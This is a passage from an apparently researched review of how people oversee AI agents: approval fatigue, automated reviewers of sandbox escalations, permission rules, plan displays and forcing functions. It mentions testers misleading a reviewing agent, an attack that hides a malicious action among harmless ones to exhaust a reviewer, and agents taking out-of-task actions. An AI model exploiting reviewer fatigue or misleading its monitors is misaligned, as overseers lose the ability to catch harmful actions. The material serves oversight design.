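*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to go beyond the sandbox, and each would have interrupted a user without the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after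 four of the denials, so it had to stop for a person three times.

In tests, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of invented cases of an agent going too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent and that it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. OpenAI was also describing its own product.

### Approval fatigue

The fall in the testers' block rate over a session fits the pattern of approval fatigue, and practitioners report the same decline in themselves. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, since it may reflect habit or a deadline.

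Fatigue explains only part of the failure, though. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had answered few prompts. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, or not understood the commands, or not cared. Reducing the number of prompts would at best have kept them catching about 17%. To do better, a designer must also change what happens when the agent stops to ask.

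Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how more review can make an agent less safe. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones, and each review uses up some attention. The reviewer's reliability is the chance of stopping a dangerous action:

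r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews. Reliability falls to 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 60%, at the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. Between the 25th and 65th reviews, every harmless action sent for review makes each later review two percentage points less reliable.

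Turan applied the model to 125 actions that he had labelled by hand:

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two thirds. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the reviewer was still fresh after 50 harmless actions, and the attack failed.

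These are simulations with no human reviewers. Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that he chose the shape of the decline without fitting it to data. The simulated reviewer never rests and starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers managed only 17% when fresh. The figure of two thirds is also a poor guide for designers. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so the safest share to review was close to the share that were risky. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, the same reasoning would probably favour far fewer stops.

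### Rules that users write in advance

Letting users decide once for a whole class of actions also reduces interruptions. AWS advises tying each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and warns that a blanket approval removes human oversight from an entire class of operations. By that standard, many of the rules Claude Code users had written were far too broad.

Yan's August 2026 experiment tested simpler rules by having people who do not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. One group approved or denied all 18 of the agent's actions. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. Each person in a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading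 private information.

| | Approved each action (34 people) | AI model referred some (44 people) | Wrote rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-task actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People settled few decisions in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that ran in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and rules allowed only 15. Every attempt to read private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. But only ten of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They may have thought it prudent to keep the choice open because they didn't know what requests would come.

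Assignment to the groups was only partly random, because Yan later added people to the rule-writing group to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, rule-writers still blocked 25 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), but only 16 of the 94 had written rules. In the full sample, the difference between rule-writers and the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment also can't show why rule-writers approved more when asked, since they saw prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask".

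Reducing the number of prompts may help less than expected. People in the second group answered ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten concerned actions they should have refused, yet they blocked no more of these actions than people who saw every action. Perhaps 18 prompts in a few minutes is too few to tire anyone. People may also have approved actions such as buying travel insurance because the actions seemed helpful, which fewer prompts would not change.

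### Where to put a demanding stop

Writing a reason takes much longer than clicking a button. At 30 seconds each, reasons for all 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take six hours, and people would soon paste in the same sentence every time. Reasons for just the three requests that reached a person would take a minute and a half. Requiring written reasons is therefore practical only at a few stops, after a sandbox, a classifier or narrow rules have dealt with routine actions.

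Filtering actions before review also helps justify a prompt that makes reviewers stricter. As in the invented example with 1,000 plans, stricter reviewers refuse fewer good plans for each bad one they catch when bad plans are more common. A filter that removes mostly harmless actions raises the share of bad ones among those left to review. But nobody reviews the bad actions that the filter lets through.

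The demanding stops should come early, before the reviewer has answered dozens of routine prompts and before the agent does anything the user cannot undo. But they should wait until the evidence exists. In the database example, the user could approve the plan at the start, when changing the approach wastes no work, and give a reason for the deletion after seeing the row counts and the state of the backup. Creating an empty database and copying tables into it would not need separate prompts. The company could also keep the old database for a month, so that staff have time to find faults in the copy before deciding whether to delete the original.

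## Showing the plan so that its errors can be found

A reviewer can find the error in step 6 of the database plan by opening the backup log. If the log is on another server and runs to thousands of lines, few reviewers will bother. The check takes seconds if the plan shows the size of the backup next to the size of the database. The way a plan is displayed can therefore affect how many errors reviewers find, even before the designer asks them to write or answer anything.

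### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh, often without noticing, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. Most earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, but in those experiments checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the ingredients, so to check the AI's answer people had to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

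A simple version of this account is that a reviewer checks a plan when:

p × q × L > k

Checking a plan is worthwhile for the reviewer only if pqL > k, where p is the chance that the plan is bad, q is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the time the reviewer would lose to a bad plan, and k is the time the check takes. Suppose that 2% of plans are bad, and that a five-minute search through the logs reveals half of the errors. The search is worthwhile only if a bad plan would take more than 500 minutes of the reviewer's time, or about eight hours. If a better display cuts the check to 30 seconds and reveals 90% of errors, the threshold drops to about 28 minutes. The formula also implies that people will check less as agents improve, because p falls. Reviewers' behaviour depends on their own loss, which may be much smaller than the company's.

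Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route to the exit went through a wall. The table shows the results for the largest mazes.

| What people saw | Overreliance |
|---|---|
| The suggested exit only | Highest, with no clear difference from written directions |
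| The route as written directions ("left, up, right...") | No clear difference from the exit alone |
| The route drawn on the maze | Lower than with the exit alone |
| A drawn route that stopped at the first wall it crossed | Lower than with the exit alone |
| A drawn route that changed colour after crossing a wall | 0% |

The written directions contained the same information as the drawn route, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves. In small mazes the drawn route made no difference, probably because people could easily find the exit without it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

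The 0% comes from only 15 people, and the task was unusually favourable because a wrong route always crossed a visible wall. The evidence against step 6 is outside the plan. Software that can colour a route after it crosses a wall could also reject the route without asking anyone. Where a program can detect an error reliably, the designer should have it block the step. A display is more useful where software can collect the relevant facts but a person has to judge them.

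In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task. She advises them to build explanations that make errors easy to spot when the task is hard.

### What explanations add on average

Most explanations of an AI's advice do little to improve people's decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people choosing between fixed options with help from an AI. Some people saw only the AI's advice, and others also saw an explanation, such as which features of the case had influenced the advice. Across the 7,706 people in this comparison, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), which means the average person with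 an explanation did better than about 54% of people without one.

Even this estimate may be too high. When Haag removed the studies with a high risk of bias, it fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. No type of explanation was reliably better than the others. Haag did not sort the studies by how much work it took to check the explanation, so the result does not test Vasconcelos and colleagues' account. None of the studies measured how well people judge a plan with several steps.

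An explanation can also save time while making people worse at finding errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had taken from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search, and a third had an explanation by a language model. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations were less likely to notice errors.

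The researchers had instructed the language model to justify the AI's answer, so most of its explanations supported that answer, right or wrong. A paragraph from the article can contradict the answer. This is a reason to show the reviewer an extract from the backup log at step 6, rather than the agent's explanation of why the backup is sound. Irons and colleagues suggest, however, that the full source may serve people better than an extract when the answer is complex.

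People may not use evidence well even when it is easy to get. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot, but overreliance on the chatbot persisted. Some participants checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. A reviewer who asks the agent whether the backup is complete makes the same mistake, because the agent is already treating it as complete.

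### Letting people edit the plan

Someone who can edit a plan has a reason to read every step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether being able to edit the plan helps. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plan before it ran, and the rest had to accept it as it was. In each half, some people could correct the agent's actions while it carried out the plan.

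The researchers rated each of the agent's six plans from 1 to 5. Three received a 5, and the other three had faults. Ranges in the table cover the groups with and without control over the agent's actions.

| Task | Rating of the agent's plan | Rating when people could edit it | People who trusted the unedited plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 80–89% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 79–89% |
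| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 90–97% |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

Editing improved the worst plan but made all three of the best ones worse. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. It never produced the correct result unedited, but did 10–13% of the time when people could edit it. On the alarm task, whose plan needed no changes, correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82% when people could edit the plan.

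Editing also did not help people know which plans to trust. Among people who could not edit, about 13% distrusted the faulty plans and about 13% distrusted the flawless ones, a d' of roughly zero. This slightly understates their judgment, because He and colleagues asked whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and the faulty credit card plan did so 78% of the time without any human correction. But at least 80% of people also trusted the currency plan, which always failed. People who could edit were no better at matching their trust to the plan's quality on any task, and were worse on the alarm task. They also found the work more demanding and frustrating, and felt less confident about the plans.

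He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible. All six had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and the fault in the currency plan depended on a rule of the experiment. Better agents will make different mistakes. They will also produce more good plans, so reviewers who edit freely will have more chances to make a good plan worse. A designer could let reviewers reject a step or request a change, and then show them exactly what the change would do before it takes effect.

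A good plan does not guarantee a correct result. In the example of the trip to Japan, the plan was flawless, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People could not have caught this error by reviewing the plan, because the agent had not yet chosen an itinerary. When people could correct the agent's actions, 22–23% of results were correct, compared with 3–6% when it acted alone.

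A smaller study of editing had similar results. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. When people saw only a language model's plan, they judged an average of 1.52 out of two plans correctly. When they could choose a step from which the model would rewrite the plan, they judged an average of 1.38 correctly. That difference could be due to chance, but their trust tended to rise when they had this option.

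Explanations raised the score significantly, to 1.76. But people gave their verdict after reading explanations that stated whether the plan was right and, if not, exactly what was wrong with it. The result therefore shows how often people accept a correct diagnosis, and they still got 12% of the decisions wrong.

### Requirements and assumptions

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better display in three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps with screenshots. In the two studies that compared displays, participants reviewed finished work, so they had more evidence than someone approving a plan in advance.

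In the opening study, people used the agent's existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three of them noticed.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the relevant screenshots, and a list of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

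| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own three questions, so some of the difference may be due to easier questions. The list of requirements and assumptions also took the longest to use, and some people found it hard to relate it to what the agent had done.

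For the last study, the researchers linked the list to the agent's full record. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
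|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who caught an error did so faster with the new display (g = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the gain could be due to chance. Accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94), and the small improvement came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. The clearest change was that people who missed an error were more confident in their wrong verdict (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

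The green ticks beside the requirements may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants could also use a web browser and redo parts of the task, which may have made accuracy similar between the two displays. People with less time or interest would probably do less of this checking.

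Speed is a poor measure of whether a display reveals errors, because finding a fact quickly helps reviewers only if they know which fact to look for. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a study in which eight people answered questions about an agent's work 38% faster with a structured display than with a standard one, but the questions specified which facts to find, such as what files the agent had produced.

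### Why a reasonable process misleads

People in the Microsoft studies who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." That may well have been true, since anyone working out the saving on aquarium passes would look up the daily and annual prices and subtract. But the agent had one of the prices wrong, and a summary of the steps looks the same whether that price is real or estimated.

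A sensible process is weak evidence that a plan is good, because bad plans usually have one too. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans are bad, and that 18 of the bad plans and 960 of the 980 good ones look reasonable. Of the 978 plans that look reasonable, 18 are bad, or 1.8%, compared with 2% of all plans. A reviewer who sees that a plan looks reasonable has therefore learned almost nothing about whether it is good, but may feel much surer that it is.

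Comparing the plan with one's own method has the same weakness when the plan's error is a false belief about the facts. Many administrators would delete the old database at the end of a move, so step 6 matches their own method. The comparison is better at revealing a missing step, such as the row count.

A designer can ask whether each item on the screen would look different if the plan were bad. For example, a failed backup would change the size of the backup file, but not a tick based on the agent's belief that the backup succeeded.

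Reviewers still need to see the steps, because they use them to make sense of the evidence. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people reviewed an agent's finished work. They understood it better and detected more errors when they could see a graph of what the agent had done than when they had only the prompt view. This is compatible with the Microsoft study, where the flowchart did worse than other summaries of the same kind of work, because a diagram of the steps can be more useful than the prompt view alone and still less useful than a list of requirements. Wu and colleagues also found that people succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence.

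### Four ways to show the same request

The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives the best evidence on what to show someone before an agent acts. It compared a conventional prompt, a fuller display and two displays in between. Many of the bad requests among its 960 decisions looked harmless on their own and broke the user's instructions only because of something the agent had done earlier, as with the invoice file for the auditor.

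Each of the 80 volunteers used one of the four displays:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact action:** the description plus the precise details, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Chronological log:** the exact action, the user's original restriction and everything the agent had done so far, in order of time.
- **Consequence display:** the same facts as the log, arranged around a statement of what the action would bring about.

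| | Conventional prompt | Exact action | Chronological log | Consequence display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Questions about the request answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
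| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

The values of d' and c are calculated from the pooled rates, as if each group of 20 volunteers were a single reviewer. Discrimination, measured by d', and readiness to reject, measured by c, both rose with each richer display.

Most of the improvement came from the extra facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence display cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The new arrangement seemed to save about five seconds per decision.

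The arrangement did not appear to help with the hardest cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each display, though these subgroups are too small to settle the matter. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to convey such a chain, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

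The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the user's restriction from that of the agent's history, because the log added both at once, and either one may account for most of the difference. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The volunteers knew only what they read on the screen about the fictional tasks, so a real user who wrote the restriction an hour ago may need less reminding than they did.

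In the earlier invented example, 20 of 1,000 plans were bad. At these rates, reviewers using the consequence display would stop about six more bad plans than with the conventional prompt, but would also wrongly refuse about 57 more good ones, or roughly nine for each additional bad plan stopped. Review would take nearly five hours longer. The written prompt in that example led to 24.5 wrong refusals for each bad plan stopped. However, the rates applied here come from an experiment in which half of the requests were bad, and they may not hold where few are.

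### Rules for the display

Hossain and colleagues built the consequence display on four rules.

The screen quotes the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer does not have to remember it. A separate test of the monitoring software behind the display suggests that general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for the user's own instructions. When the software could compare actions with those instructions, it detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without that comparison, it detected 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

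The screen should show the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient as the software recorded them, because the agent's description may be wrong. In step 6, for example, the agent could describe the action as "clean up the old database" when the command points to the new one. If any detail changes after the reviewer approves the action, the system should check it again.

The plan should include one statement of the **combined consequence** of the action and the earlier steps that give it its meaning. In the invoice example, the statement is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. This is not labelled a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction. For step 6, the statement might be that the deletion would leave the copy on the new server as the only complete set of customer records.

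Each claim should link to its evidence, so that the reviewer can open the recorded events behind it. Where evidence is missing, the screen should show a gap. For example, a backup that nobody has tested should be labelled "not tested" and have no tick beside it.

The last rule matters most when the software is wrong. In a test without human reviewers, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on six. In the experiment with volunteers, every statement they read was correct. A statement that sounds certain but leaves out the crucial fact could create the same false confidence as the green ticks in the Microsoft study. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment that shows people deliberately wrong or incomplete statements and measures whether they notice.

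The rules also need to be adapted somewhat for plans, because the agent has done little yet that the display could show. At that point, the designer can check the plan's claims about the present, such as "last night's backup is complete". Software can look up the backup's size and status and show them beside step 6. For claims about the future, the plan can show only which evidence will come later and which step must wait for it.

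## Getting the user's own judgment before the recommendation

Even a good display shows reviewers the agent's answer before they have thought of their own. Someone who opens the database plan checks each of its six steps and may never ask what a database move needs. The alternative is to have reviewers work out some of the answer before they see the plan.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or suggestion to pull later judgments towards it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards random numbers. In one of the study's experiments, participants produced the number themselves by throwing two dice.

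An AI's recommendation may anchor people as a dice roll can, but unlike the roll, it usually carries information about the case. If the advice is right nine times out of ten, moving towards it can be good reasoning. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) measures anchoring by the probability that a person's decision agrees with the AI's prediction. That probability also rises when people have good grounds to trust the AI, so agreement is evidence of anchoring mainly when the person knew enough to give a different answer.

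A plan may anchor people more thoroughly than a number does, because it also determines which steps they consider. A reviewer who has already written "copy, count the rows, switch over, keep the old one for a while" can compare the AI's plan with their own. But their own plan could also become an anchor, since Berger and colleagues found that people often reject correct advice that contradicts their view.

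### What people had to do in the 2021 experiment

Later work on forcing functions usually cites the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers analysed answers from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals online. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

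A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the next-highest one. Each person worked under two randomly chosen conditions and answered 12 scored questions in each, three of which came with wrong advice.

| Condition | What people had to do |
|---|---|
| No AI | Answer from the photograph alone |
| Explanation | Answer with the AI's suggestion on the screen from the start, including the ingredients it had recognised and figures for four replacements |
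| Uncertainty | The same, with the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure |
| On demand (forcing) | Answer from the photograph, or click a button to see the suggestion and explanation |
| Update (forcing) | Give an answer without the AI, then see the suggestion and explanation and keep or change the answer |
| Wait (forcing) | Wait 30 seconds, while a message said that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion and explanation appeared |

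Only the update design required people to commit to a judgment. Nobody had to write a reason, and people in the on-demand condition could finish without opening the advice. Some later accounts misdescribe these interventions. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes them as a checklist, or a timer that stops people from answering too quickly. Buçinca and colleagues mention checklists only as an example from other fields, and their 30-second wait delayed the AI's suggestion.

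### What the forcing designs changed

The table shows the results for choosing the ingredient. The last row is calculated from the others, given that a quarter of the scored questions came with wrong advice.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
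| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy was no better than when people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and it stayed below the AI's own 75%. Accuracy rose by about 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but seems to have fallen by about five points on the rest.

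If choosing the AI's ingredient counts as accepting its advice, d', which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, rises from about 0.2 to about 0.5. The estimate is rough because it uses group averages and the wrong advice came with different meals from the right advice. Still, it suggests that people became more discerning as well as more suspicious. But if only 2% of the advice had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have lowered overall accuracy by four or five percentage points.

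The result also depends on how answers are scored. On the full answer (the right ingredient and its best replacement), overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. When the advice was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose significantly, but only from 3% to 9%.

The task suited forcing functions well because the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could find its mistake by comparing the list with the photograph. That is much more like noticing a missing step in a plan than noticing that step 6 depends on a failed backup.

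The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait. Jessica's blog post *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) suggests treating the effect of an interruption as the baseline that more elaborate designs have to beat, since it estimates how much people gain just by paying attention. An experiment on plan review could measure this baseline by giving one group a plain delay.

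### Who benefits and who objects

The average ratings only weakly support the trade-off that Buçinca and colleagues report, in which people liked the most effective designs least. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 when the suggestion appeared at once and 3.62 with forcing, and their trust at 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex.

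The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. Where people handled wrong advice better, they tended to report trusting the system less and wanting to use it less. But people who catch an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less, so the correlation does not show that the extra effort put them off.

The researchers also used four questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into two groups at the median score. The table covers only the task questions where the advice was wrong.

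| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Right ingredient, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |
| Fully correct answer, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Fully correct answer, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |

Of these four gains, only the last was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions mostly help people who already like to think hard (those with a high "need for cognition"), and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence that one group benefits more is thin, though. Both groups gained about the same on the ingredient, and finding a significant gain in only one group does not show that the two gains differ. People with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while the others rated both kinds of design about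 equally.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of psychiatric decisions, AI recommendations biased 373 people's judgments of the risk of violence, and three forcing interventions failed to reduce that bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. A company can seldom choose its reviewers by personality, so it should test a forcing function on the staff who will use it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

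### Delaying the advice or showing it on request

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of simpler advice. People decided whether two photographs showed the same man, and an AI advised "match" or "mismatch". The AI was right 92.5% of the time, so wrong advice was rarer than in the meal experiment.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs. For the other half, they could press a key to see it, and did so for 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask for its verdict. When it was wrong, they seemed to do better if they had to ask, but that difference could be chance.

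People who asked for the AI's advice followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure, and people who are unsure have trouble noticing that advice is wrong. Giving advice only on request therefore seems to protect people from wrong advice mainly when they don't ask for it.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked for it in 12% of cases where the verdict was right and 20% where it was wrong, so asking for the score was a weak sign that the verdict was wrong. After asking, people followed the AI less, even when it was right, and overall accuracy again did not improve.

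The last experiment, with 86 people, comes closest to asking for the user's judgment first. For some pairs, people answered alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The table compares this with showing the verdict immediately. The agreement rates and d' are calculated from the shares Kokje and colleagues report.

| | Verdict shown at once | Own answer first, verdict only on disagreement |
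|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI when it was right | 94% | 96% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Discrimination (d') | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject more correct advice. In this experiment, however, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were about as good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The small difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

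People responded well when the AI contradicted them, switching to its answer in 59% of the cases where it was right and only 16% of those where it was wrong. But 26% of the AI's wrong verdicts matched the person's own first answer. Nothing appeared on the screen in those cases, so the mistake went uncorrected.

A system that stopped only when the user's plan and the agent's plan disagreed would fail on step 6 in the same way. Many administrators would delete the old database at the end of a move, so their own plan would match the agent's. Neither plan would lead them to the backup log. The reviewer should see the evidence for an irreversible step even when both plans include it.

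### Giving part of the answer

Designers can also leave part of the AI's answer for the user to work out. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when given partial solutions than when given no explanation, and least when given complete solutions. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account that people check more when checking is easy. A complete solution may be easier to check because the user does not have to fill in the gaps.

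Leaving out only the conclusion may work better. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people made better decisions and learned more when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, however, withholding the conclusion did not reliably improve people's choices about when to follow advice. A designer who tries this with step 6 should leave out the agent's remark that the backup is complete but still show the facts about the backup.

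### Writing an answer before seeing the AI's text

A plan is text, so a reviewer can edit it as well as accept or reject it. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) studied a similar case in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions each about matters such as leave and travel rules. For each question, employees had the relevant company document and an answer suggested by an AI. Half of the suggestions were hallucinations, meaning that they sounded relevant but the document did not support them.

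Each employee had one of three forcing functions for half of the questions:

- **Formulate:** write an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then submit either text or a mixture.
- **Read first:** read the document before seeing the rest of the task.
- **Highlight:** see the passages of the document that most resemble the AI's suggestion in colour.

Hallucinations lowered the quality of the final answers from 5.77 to 4.34 on the researchers' scale, and no forcing function reliably reduced this drop. The paper lists better overall quality among its findings, but its test of that effect was not significant (p = 0.079).

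People already chose well between suggestions, which left little room for improvement. With the document beside them and a warning to check it, they used text from 92% of the sound suggestions and only 13% of the hallucinations. The study was also small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Its account of how people went wrong is more useful for plan review. Some kept a correct answer but added the AI's incorrect one to it. One person told an employee that they could "of course" use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking, then told them to book with their own card. Another person, in the Formulate group, first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the AI's hallucinated suggestion and submitted a version of it.

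A reviewer who drafts a plan first could make the same kind of mistake by adding "keep the old database for a month" while leaving step 6 in place. So the interface should show the two plans side by side and prompt the reviewer to resolve each conflict.

A forcing function may also affect how people handle tasks that don't have one. On such questions, people in the Formulate group, who sometimes had to write their own answer, used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the Highlight group. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that the Formulate group saved effort when they could. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but a trial of a demanding review step should also measure how carefully people review when that step is absent.

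### Evidence without a recommendation

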